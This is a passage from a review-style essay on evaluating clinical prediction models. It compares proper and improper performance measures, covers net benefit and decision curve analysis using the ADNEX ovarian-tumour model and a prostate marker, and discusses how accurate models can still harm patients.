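Recalibration improved every strictly proper measure and worsened most of the improper classification measures. A researcher who presented the recalibrated formula as a new model and compared its accuracy with the original's would conclude that the original was better by ten percentage points.

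The percentages imply that the recalibrated model found 427 of the 434 cancers, 13 more than before, and flagged 269 benign tumours, 105 more than before. That is about eight extra unnecessary operations for each extra cancer found. Surgeons who use a 10% threshold accept up to nine, so the change is just worthwhile and net benefit rises slightly. Accuracy falls because the recalibrated model makes 105 new errors and corrects only 13.

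Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated and tested the model on the same women, so the calibration results and the Brier score are probably slightly better than they would be on new patients, but that does not explain the fall in accuracy.

At a threshold of 10%, recalibration hardly changed net benefit, and 105 more women would have had advanced surgery they did not need. A surgeon might reasonably object to this, but that would mean their threshold is higher than 10%. The original formula was in effect using a threshold of about 20%, which nobody could see from the number on the screen. With the recalibrated formula, the surgeon can set the threshold at 20% and get roughly the same decisions as before.

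### The F1 score

Machine-learning researchers often report F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the original ADNEX at 10%, this is 828 / 1,012, or 0.82.

F1 leaves out the true negatives. If the surgeons had seen another 1,000 women with benign tumours and the model had correctly flagged none of them, F1 would still be 0.82, although the model would have spared those women an operation. F1 also depends on which outcome researchers label as the event. If they count a benign tumour as the event, with every decision unchanged, F1 drops from 0.82 to 0.76.

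F1 fails the second test because it neither plainly describes the predictions nor soundly measures the decisions. It ignores true negatives and counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm. No clinician chose those weights, and they contradict the 10% threshold.

Some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts to measure the correlation between the model's classifications and the true outcomes. It is also improper, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.48 when ADNEX was recalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues limit their objections to models that support decisions about patients. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions on a scan, where there may be no clear way to count true negatives.

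### Reclassification measures

Two other improper measures matter especially here because researchers designed them to show that a new model beats an old one. Cook (2018) explains their appeal in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*. Many promising markers for cardiovascular disease were strongly associated with the disease but barely changed the AUROC when added to an existing model, which made the whole field look unproductive.

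The net reclassification improvement (NRI) is based on moves between risk categories and is the sum of two differences:

1. Among patients with the event, the share who move up minus the share who move down.
2. Among patients without the event, the share who move down minus the share who move up.

With only two categories, the NRI is the change in sensitivity plus the change in specificity. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, recalibration raised sensitivity by 0.03 and lowered specificity by 0.23, so the NRI is −0.20. By this measure, correcting the probabilities made the model much worse. Someone could also start from the recalibrated formula, present the original as an improvement, and report an NRI of +0.20 for a model whose probabilities are wrong.

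Testing on new patients does not remove the problem. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* shows that the NRI is likely to be positive on a large independent dataset even when the added marker carries no information about the outcome. A category-free version of the NRI counts any rise or fall in a patient's probability, however small. In *Net Reclassification Indices*, Kerr, Wang and colleagues warn that this version can overstate a marker's value, even in independent data. For researchers who want a single number, they recommend the improvement in net benefit.

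The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) uses the probabilities themselves. Researchers take the average predicted probability among patients with the event, subtract the average among patients without it, and compare this gap between the two models. However, exaggerated probabilities can widen the gap. One of the altered versions in Van Calster and colleagues' simulation divided probabilities below the prevalence by ten and pushed the others close to 100%. The gap rose from 0.163 for the true probabilities to 0.320, giving an IDI of +0.16 in favour of the altered version.

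*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) reports simulations in which the net reclassification index and the integrated discrimination improvement could show an improvement over the model that had generated the data, even though no new information had been added. The AUROC and the Brier score could not be inflated in this way.

Cook takes a milder view. In large samples, the IDI is equivalent to a rescaled Brier score, and the NRI is proper if researchers place the single cut-off at the event rate. But the simulation suggests that the equivalence between the IDI and the Brier score depends on good calibration. For the true probabilities, the gap and the rescaled Brier score were almost identical (0.163 and 0.162), but for the exaggerated version they were 0.320 and −0.276. Cook also points out that the event rate is often a poor cut-off for treatment. In the Women's Health Study,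 the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%, while the threshold for considering statins was 7.5%. A cut-off at the average risk would put 28% of the women in the high-risk group.

Reporting the NRI separately for patients with and without the event, as Cook advises, avoids the worst misreading. In the ADNEX example, a reader would see that 3% of the women with cancer moved in the right direction and 23% of the women without cancer moved in the wrong one, and could then decide whether the trade was worthwhile. But those two percentages are just the changes in sensitivity and specificity, which clinicians already know.

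### AUROC or AUPRC when events are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, when events are rare. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, then on 1,000 events and 10,000 non-events. The ROC curves were the same for both datasets. At one point on one of these curves, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives in the first dataset and 1,600 in the second, so the PPV fell from about 75% to about 25%. Only the precision-recall curve showed this drop.

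Two of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one put many more of the events at the top of its ranking and had a higher AUPRC. That classifier is more useful if staff have time to check only the highest-scoring patients. Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar pattern in real data when they compared five programs that search for genes. In a set of 13,555 candidates with 111 real genes, the program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another had a lower AUROC (0.772) but a higher AUPRC (0.106).

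McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that the AUPRC is generally better for rare events. They first show exactly how the two measures differ. Take each patient with the event in turn and set the threshold t at that patient's score. Let FPR(t) be the share of patients without the event who score above the threshold, F(t) the share of all patients who do, and φ the prevalence. Then

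AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − φ) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)].

The AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of patients flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so each false positive there counts for more.

The AUPRC can give much more credit for moving a patient with the event up one place near the top of a ranking than for the same move lower down. Suppose two of ten patients have the event and the model ranks them second and fifth. The AUROC is 0.75 and the AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.45. If an improved model moves the patient in second place to first, the AUROC rises to 0.81 and the AUPRC to 0.70. If it instead moves the patient in fifth place to fourth, the AUROC again rises to 0.81, but the AUPRC rises only to 0.50.

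McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the event is. In cancer screening, the worst mistake is giving a low score to a patient who has cancer, and the AUPRC gives such mistakes the least weight. The AUPRC suits tasks such as picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters.

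They also argue that the AUPRC can be unfair when a disease is more common in one group than another. Patients from the higher-prevalence group tend to fill the top of the ranking, so the quickest way to raise the AUPRC is to rank that group better. In a simulation with event rates of 5% and 1%, they improved a model step by step, each time keeping the change that most increased the AUPRC. In the more realistic version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. When they maximised the AUROC instead, the ranking improved in both groups. The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four public datasets, the bias grew as the groups' event rates moved apart, but the results were mixed where the rates were similar. The mathematical proof also assumes perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group.

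The claim that rare events call for the AUPRC is much more common than arguments for it. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's evidence is strongest for precision-recall curves that a person reads. McDermott and colleagues object to ranking models by the area under the curve, but they accept that the curves can be useful to people who are about to deploy a model. Van Calster and colleagues also object to the area, because the harm of a false alarm depends on the decision being made rather than on prevalence. A false alarm for a rare disease may lead to just a phone call or to an operation.

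False alarms from an early warning score use up nurses' time, so the AUPRC weights errors in a sensible direction. But the size of those weights depends on the model's flag rate, not on the burden of a wasted check. The AUPRC also changes with prevalence, because random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. A hospital that has roughly settled on a sensitivity can compare PPVs at that sensitivity, as Edelson and colleagues did at Yale.

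### The recommended set

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation study report four things:

1. **The AUROC**, for discrimination.
2. **A calibration plot**, with a smooth curve instead of only grouped points. For internal validation, the calibration slope may be enough.
3. **A measure of clinical utility**, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
4. **A plot of the predicted probabilities**, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

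The last is probably the least familiar. For ADNEX, it shows that most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the malignant ones were spread more widely over moderate and high values. Readers can see how many patients fall near a threshold, where a small error in the probability would change the decision.

Researchers may add sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, as descriptive measures. Van Calster and colleagues require the pairs because a model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone. They advise against F1, accuracy, the AUPRC and other measures that summarise classification in one number. They treat the Brier score as optional because separate results for discrimination and calibration show more clearly what is wrong with a model.

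This advice is mainly about assessing one model. The review does not discuss comparisons in detail, but it does say that overall measures such as the Brier score become more useful when researchers choose between models. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) go further in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, arguing that the AUROC can make a badly calibrated model look more reliable than it is, because it describes how the model would perform if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. They propose a modified log loss, averaged over the range of prevalences a clinic might see and adjusted for how serious each type of error is. Developers could then rank models by one number, but they would first have to agree on the range and on how serious each error is.

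Scores such as RMI and NEWS give points, so researchers cannot calculate a Brier score or draw a calibration plot for them without converting the points to probabilities. The AUROC and pairs such as sensitivity and specificity need no conversion, which is a practical reason to keep these familiar measures in a head-to-head comparison.

### Should ease of understanding be a third test?

Van Calster and colleagues say a measure should ideally also have an intuitive interpretation, but they do not test for this. They consider interpretability subjective, since it depends on a reader's background and on what the reader is used to. This reasoning has some merit, because clinicians once had to learn sensitivity too, and if familiarity decided the choice, no better measure could replace an established one.

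Yet the review still uses interpretability informally, criticising F1 and the AUPRC for having no clear meaning and counting the AUROC's clear meaning in its favour. That meaning is clear to a statistician, but the Dutch clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed found that the AUROC lacked context. Hicks, Strumke and colleagues (2022), in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, say that many clinicians do not find performance measures easy to understand, and make no exception for the common ones.

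Leaving out whether clinicians understand the measures is a gap, at least in a review that also advises the people who use the models. Properness determines which measures a developer can safely optimise and which a statistician should use to rank models, but not what to show a surgeon, who could misread a calibration plot and make a worse decision than with a plain PPV. Familiarity varies from reader to reader, but understanding can be measured. Researchers could give clinicians the same two models described in different measures and count how many choose the better one.

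## The case for judging a model by the decisions it changes

Doctors use clinical prediction models to make decisions, so some researchers argue that a validation study should report how good those decisions are. Discrimination and calibration don't measure this, so if one model ranks patients better and another gives more accurate probabilities, a hospital can't determine from these measures which to choose, or whether it would do better with no model.

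*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. If doctors biopsy them all, they find 25 high-grade cancers, the kind that needs treatment. If they biopsy only the men who also test positive for a new marker, they spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three of the cancers. The marker has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 33%, but those figures don't show whether doctors should use it, because that depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

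In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to include that judgement. Their method needs only the validation data and a range of reasonable decision thresholds, whereas a full decision analysis needs outside data on costs, treatment effects and patients' preferences.

### The decision threshold as an exchange rate

A surgeon who sets a decision threshold makes a judgement about harm. The 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, because one in ten women with a 10% risk has cancer.

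Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the general argument. Let P be the gain from treating a patient who has the event, and L the loss from treating a patient who does not. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is pP and the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is larger. At the threshold t the two are equal, so

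L / P = t / (1 − t).

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold, which set how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive. At 5% the odds are 1/19, which suits a surgeon who worries more about missing cancers. They are 1/9 at 10% and 2/3 at 40%. At 50% they are 1, so an unnecessary operation is as bad as a missed cancer. Nobody has to put a number on P or L separately, since only their ratio matters.

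### Net benefit, worked for ADNEX

Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both kinds of result on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and n is the number of patients. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and has to convert one currency before subtracting.

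For the 894 women in the ADNEX example and a threshold of 10%, there are three strategies to compare.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery if ADNEX gives 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.485 − 0.515/9 = 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.443 is equivalent to finding 44 cancers in every 100 women with no unnecessary advanced operations. The maximum here is 0.485, the prevalence of cancer.

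The net benefit of ADNEX is 0.0144 higher than that of operating on everyone. Few people can interpret that number directly, but dividing it by the exchange rate (multiplying by nine) converts it to 0.13, or about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no net loss of detected cancers. ADNEX does miss 20 cancers, but it spares 296 women an unnecessary operation. At nine operations per cancer, the missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving 116 among 894 women, or 13 per 100.

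Like F1, net benefit has no term for true negatives, but it divides by the total number of patients, so true negatives still affect the result. If ADNEX correctly left another 1,000 women with benign tumours unflagged, its lead in net benefit over operating on everyone would grow from 0.014 to 0.065, because operating on everyone would harm those women.

Net benefit also falls when probabilities are badly wrong near the threshold. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but cut the net benefit to 0, and surgeons would do far better to operate on everyone than to follow the model.

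### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A single threshold does not suit every doctor or patient, so researchers repeat the calculation over a range:

1. Choose a threshold.
2. Count the true and false positives at that threshold.
3. Calculate the net benefit with the matching exchange rate.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds in the range.
5. Do the same for every competing model, and for treating everyone and no one.

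A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone falls as the threshold rises, because each unnecessary treatment carries more weight, and reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best.

The prostate marker illustrates why a range is useful.

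| Threshold | Most biopsies accepted per cancer found | Net benefit, biopsy everyone | Net benefit, biopsy if marker positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The lines cross at about 11%. The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers, so it helps only if a missed cancer is less than about eight times as bad as a needless biopsy. A man who is very worried about cancer should have the biopsy whatever the marker result. Vickers and colleagues also plotted a hypothetical prediction model with an AUROC of 0.822, which had a higher net benefit than using the marker or biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 5% to 20%. A doctor could recommend that model without asking exactly how a patient weighs the harms.

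Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing advanced surgery, and that ADNEX also had a higher net benefit than both default strategies throughout that range.

Researchers can compare two models on one plot if they test both on the same patients. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted two models to data on 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study, 1,403 of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. One model used only cholesterol, and the other added sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure. The larger model had the higher net benefit at every threshold, but the gap was visible only between about 20% and 50%. The cholesterol model did better than the default strategies only between about 15% and 35%. They tested the models on the same data they used to fit them, so both curves are probably somewhat too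 high.

A decision curve can also show that an established score is no use at the threshold where doctors apply it. Vickers and colleagues cite a UK comparison of cardiovascular models in which QRISK, developed on British patients, had a higher net benefit than the Framingham score. At one widely used threshold, the Framingham score's net benefit was zero or negative, so treating no one would have been at least as good.

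The same was true of RMI, the older ovarian score. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* pooled net benefit for women who had surgery, assuming that doctors accept up to ten referrals to a cancer centre for each cancer referred. Net benefit was 0.29 for ADNEX and 0.19 for RMI at its usual cut-off of 200, a difference equivalent to referring ten more cancers per 100 women with no extra false alarms. The pooled figures imply a prevalence of about a third, at which referring everyone would have a net benefit of about 0.26, so under this assumption RMI was worse than having no score.

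Part of RMI's poor result comes from its cut-off, which suits doctors who worry more about needless referrals than a 10% threshold implies. A lower cut-off would make the comparison fairer. The reviewers cite data from 23 Italian centres in which ADNEX still did better than RMI with a cut-off of 25. Three of the reviewers belong to the group that developed ADNEX, although two independent colleagues assessed the studies linked to that group.

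Choosing a cut-off by the Youden index, as was done for the TRANSFUSE score, has a similar problem. Rousson and Zumbrunn found that a cut-off of 30.6% maximised the index for their larger model, then calculated the net benefit of using that cut-off for doctors with other thresholds. The net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or no one as the doctor's threshold moved away from 30.6%.

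Developers could also train models to maximise net benefit directly. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, compared this with ordinary training, which minimises log loss, for three kinds of model on 44 datasets. Logistic regression gained slightly (0.577 against 0.567, on a scale where 1 is perfect), though the interval for the gain just included zero. The more flexible models did no better than with log loss, and one type may have done worse. Log loss therefore seems a reasonable training objective even for models that will be judged by net benefit.

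### How large a gain is worth the trouble

In strict decision theory, the strategy with the highest net benefit should be chosen, however small its advantage. This ignores the work of running the model. The test tradeoff accounts for that work by giving the number of patients who must have the test for each extra true positive, which is 1 divided by the gain in net benefit.

In *Reporting and interpreting decision curve analysis*, Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues consider adding a transrectal ultrasound scan to a risk model for high-grade prostate cancer. The scan increased net benefit by 0.0114, so it is worthwhile if doctors would scan about 88 men (1/0.0114) to find one more high-grade cancer. At a 10% risk threshold, the gain can also be multiplied by nine to express it as one needless biopsy avoided for every ten men scanned. A urologist can judge whether avoiding one biopsy justifies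 ten uncomfortable scans.

Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX has a tradeoff of about 69 women assessed per extra cancer, or about eight per unnecessary operation avoided. That is a small burden for a calculation based on a blood test and an ultrasound scan, especially if the woman would have had both anyway.

Alternatively, researchers can subtract the harm of the test from the model's net benefit. They ask doctors how many patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtract 1 divided by that number. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model that needs an MRI scan. If doctors would do no more than 30 scans per high-grade cancer, the deduction is 0.033 at every threshold. A deduction of that size would eliminate ADNEX's lead, so this method can change the result of a comparison when a test is expensive or unpleasant.

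### Who sets the threshold?

The exchange rate is subjective, and critics can fairly ask whose opinion it represents. Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers don't need the correct threshold, only a range that excludes unreasonable ones. In their example, a urologist would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, but has colleagues who would biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because the procedure carries about a 4% risk of infection, and that few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%.

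Trial data can sometimes supply the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as harmful as a heart attack, the drug's expected benefit equals its expected harm for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

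Vickers and colleagues also point out that the question can't be avoided. If nobody knows whether a 40% risk is high or low for a given decision, the model cannot guide that decision, whichever measure researchers report. This is a good reply to the claim that sensitivity or the AUROC is more objective. A hospital that reports sensitivity has chosen a cut-off, and so has accepted an unstated exchange rate.

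The reply is weaker on the role of patients. Vickers and colleagues think that patients need not help set the range, because a wide enough range covers their differences. That works when one model is best across the whole range. When the curves cross inside it, as they do for the prostate marker, the best model differs between patients, and a hospital that builds one threshold into its software makes the same choice for all of them.

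### Too wide a range, and a threshold chosen afterwards

Researchers can also misuse the freedom to choose the range of thresholds. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) warns against plotting thresholds that no reasonable person would use, such as demanding an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. A worse error is to choose the threshold from the results. Suppose a cancer model has the highest net benefit only between 25% and 50%. Some researchers would recommend using it at those thresholds, or report that it "showed net benefit over a wide range". But doctors usually biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where this model is worse than biopsying everyone, so using it would do harm.

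Researchers can prevent this by naming the decision and fixing the range before they see the results. They also have to correct the decision curve for overfitting, which many do for the AUROC but forget for net benefit. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the event. The model's AUROC on the same patients is typically about 0.70, although it has no predictive value. An uncorrected decision curve could make such a model look useful.

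### Do confidence intervals belong on net benefit?

Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for every measure in their core set except the measure of clinical utility. The argument for the exception comes from decision theory. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine someone hurrying home and choosing between two buses. One has averaged 30 minutes and the other 35, and the difference is not statistically significant. The person still has to take a bus, and should take the one that has been faster. Similarly, a doctor has to make a decision for the patient, and should choose the option that has done better even if the difference is not statistically significant.

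Vickers was more open to intervals in the 2008 paper, which says that clinicians may reasonably want to be sure a model is unlikely to make things worse before they abandon a well-accepted practice. This seems right for a hospital, which can keep its present practice while someone collects more data, unlike the traveller, who has to get home today. Changing software and retraining staff also cost money that the net benefit formula leaves out.

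An approximate 95% interval for ADNEX's gain over operating on everyone, calculated from the same 894 women, runs from about 0.004 to 0.025, or between 3 and 23 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because it depends so much on the number of cancers missed. ADNEX missed 20, and there would have been no gain if it had missed 33.

Some statisticians prefer to report a probability. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) presents software that estimates the chance that a model beats the default strategies, and the chance that it beats all its competitors. The comparison of RMI and ADNEX reports a related figure, the probability that a model would be useful in a new centre. For women who had surgery, it was 96% for ADNEX and 15% for RMI. When the analysis also included women managed without surgery, it rose to 99%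 for ADNEX and 58% for RMI. A manager can use such a probability more directly than an interval, and can still choose the strategy with the best average.

### Limited staff and beds

The standard net benefit calculation assumes that every flagged patient gets the treatment. Cancer centres have a fixed number of beds, so when more patients qualify than can be treated, the calculation can favour the wrong strategy.

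Based on the pooled results, if a third of women have cancer, ADNEX at 10% refers about 46 of every 100 women, 31 of them with cancer. RMI at 200 refers about 26, of whom 20 have cancer. ADNEX is clearly better if the centre has a place for every woman referred. But if the centre can take only 26 women and accepts them in order of arrival, about 17 of the women given a place will have cancer with ADNEX, three fewer than with RMI.

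If a centre has too few places for every woman whose predicted risk reaches 10%, it could give the places to the women with the highest predicted risks, which in effect raises the threshold. The published net benefit of 0.29 for ADNEX applies only where there are enough places for everyone who reaches 10%. Researchers can plan for a shortage by asking how many patients the service can treat and calculating net benefit under that limit.

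### Many readers do not understand the curves

Advocates of decision curves admit that many people find them confusing. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues mention a respected epidemiologist who had met at most a couple of people able to explain what the curves meant. They had also attended talks where the speaker showed a decision curve and then admitted they didn't understand it. By then, more than 1,000 publications had cited the original paper. More than 1,500 papers mentioned the method in their abstracts in 2022 alone, so many researchers may be publishing a plot that neither they nor their readers can interpret.

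Vickers and colleagues suggest relabelling a decision curve's vertical axis "benefit" and its horizontal axis "preference", with one end for people worried about disease and the other for people worried about the biopsy. They also stress that decision curves are a research tool, not meant for doctors to use with patients. This helps their case, because a doctor doesn't need to read the plot if the paper also states that the model would avoid 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women. But doctors then have to trust the researchers' choice of range. Vickers and colleagues also don't test, in their guide, whether the new labels improve understanding.

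### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A decision curve drawn from old records assumes that treating the patients a model selects will do them good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where this assumption fails badly. The hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but the treatment has side effects, so it decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longer. To identify them, it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour has been growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

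Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone had radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived six months, which gives the model an AUROC of 0.60. After the change, the first group is treated as before and 60 still survive, but the second group goes without treatment and only 20 survive. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Twenty more patients have died, yet a hospital monitoring the AUROC would conclude that its model had improved.

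A decision curve drawn before the change would have given no warning. In the old records, at a threshold of 50%, the model has a net benefit of 0.10 and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0. Net benefit counts each treated survivor as a success, whether or not the treatment contributed to their survival.

A model's AUROC can also fall because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that when no one received a preventive drug, 30 of 100 patients the model rated high-risk had a heart attack, compared with 10 of 100 it rated low-risk. Doctors then start treating the high-risk patients, and heart attacks in that group fall from 30 to 20. The model's AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance even though using it had prevented ten heart attacks.

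A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad, depending on how doctors treated patients before the model and on whom the model selects for treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

| Patients the new policy treats | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
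|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when actual survival is now 20%. In the heart attack example, it predicts a 30% risk when the actual risk is now 20%. Both models are now miscalibrated, though using the first has led to deaths and using the second has helped patients.

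These proofs and simulations concern a simplified setting and are not evidence that hospitals are using such models now. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and models have many inputs. But the simulations produced harmful models whose AUROCs rose even without extreme treatment effects, and the reasoning behind the example is common. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

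The danger is greatest for prognostic models, because treatment can change the event they predict. It is smaller for ADNEX because a tumour is already benign or malignant when the surgeon sees the prediction, so using the model can't make its predictions come true. Validating ADNEX still doesn't show whether advanced surgery helps women with cancer as much as a 10% threshold implies.

### What impact studies and trials add

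Impact studies can measure whether clinicians who have the model look at its prediction, whether it changes what they do, and whether patients do better as a result. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors always looked at the prediction and acted on it, so a model can have an excellent decision curve and still achieve nothing because doctors ignore it. Vickers and colleagues accept that doctors don't always follow the prediction, and give the example of an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy although the predicted risk is low.

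The easiest impact study compares patients before and after a hospital introduces the model. Its results are easy to misread, because other policies may change at the same time and outcomes may already have been improving. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. The difference in average outcomes between their patients and the other caregivers' patients estimates the model's effect. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 50% six-month survival with the old policy and 40% with the model, regardless of the AUROC.

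These trials have to be large. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% with 80% power takes about 6,700 patients per group if researchers randomise patients individually. In a cluster trial, which randomises caregivers instead, each patient adds less information because patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per caregiver and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the requirement doubles to about 13,400 per group. Where such a trial is impossible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies as the next best option.

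A hospital that has already deployed a model can at least track treatment decisions and patient outcomes alongside accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that FDA and European Medicines Agency guidance on monitoring AI after deployment focused on predictive performance. Tracking predictive performance would not have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy policy.

They would also prefer a model that estimates each patient's survival with and without radiotherapy, so that the hospital could treat those with the most to gain. To build one, developers would need large randomised trials of the treatment with detailed patient records, or observational data that include every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another, and few hospitals' records are that complete.

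## Do the different measures pick different models?

Which of two scores looks better can depend on the measure, even when both are tested on the same patients. Suppose researchers test two yes/no scores on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event. Score A has the higher sensitivity (90% versus 70%), and score B has the higher specificity (85% versus 60%).

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
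| True positives | 90 | 70 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| False positives | 360 | 135 |
| True negatives | 540 | 765 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 83.5% |
| PPV | 20% | 34% |
| NPV | 98.2% | 96.2% |
| Youden index | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

B has higher accuracy, PPV, Youden index and F1, while A has higher NPV. Net benefit weights each false positive by the odds of the threshold t, so it depends on the user's choice of t. It is 0.090 − 0.360 × t/(1 − t) for A and 0.070 − 0.135 × t/(1 − t) for B.

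| Threshold | Score A | Score B | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.000 | 0.036 | −0.125 |

A catches 20 more events than B and raises 225 more false alarms, or 11.25 for each extra event. A is better for a doctor who would accept more than 11.25 false alarms to catch one more event, which means a risk threshold below 1/12.25, or about 8%. Above that threshold, B is better.

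### The threshold behind each measure

Accuracy is a suitable measure only when the decision threshold is 50%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising the Youden index amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence, which is 10% in this example. At that threshold, net benefit equals the prevalence times the Youden index (0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 for A and 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 for B). The Youden index therefore ranks the two models correctly for a doctor whose threshold is 10%, but wrongly for one who acts at 5%.

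F1 can also favor a less clinically useful test. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) considered tests for a cancer that can be fatal if doctors miss it. The most sensitive test had the highest net benefit, but F1 was highest for a more specific test.

The Brier score, a proper measure, can also favour the wrong model for a given decision. Suppose each score comes with correct probabilities, so that A gives its flagged patients a 20% risk and the others 1.8%, and B gives 34% and 3.8%. The Brier score is 0.082 for A and 0.075 for B, so B looks better, but a doctor with a 5% threshold should still use A. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that this happens because the Brier score in effect averages over every threshold from 0 to 100% with equal weight, including many that no doctor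 would use for the decision.

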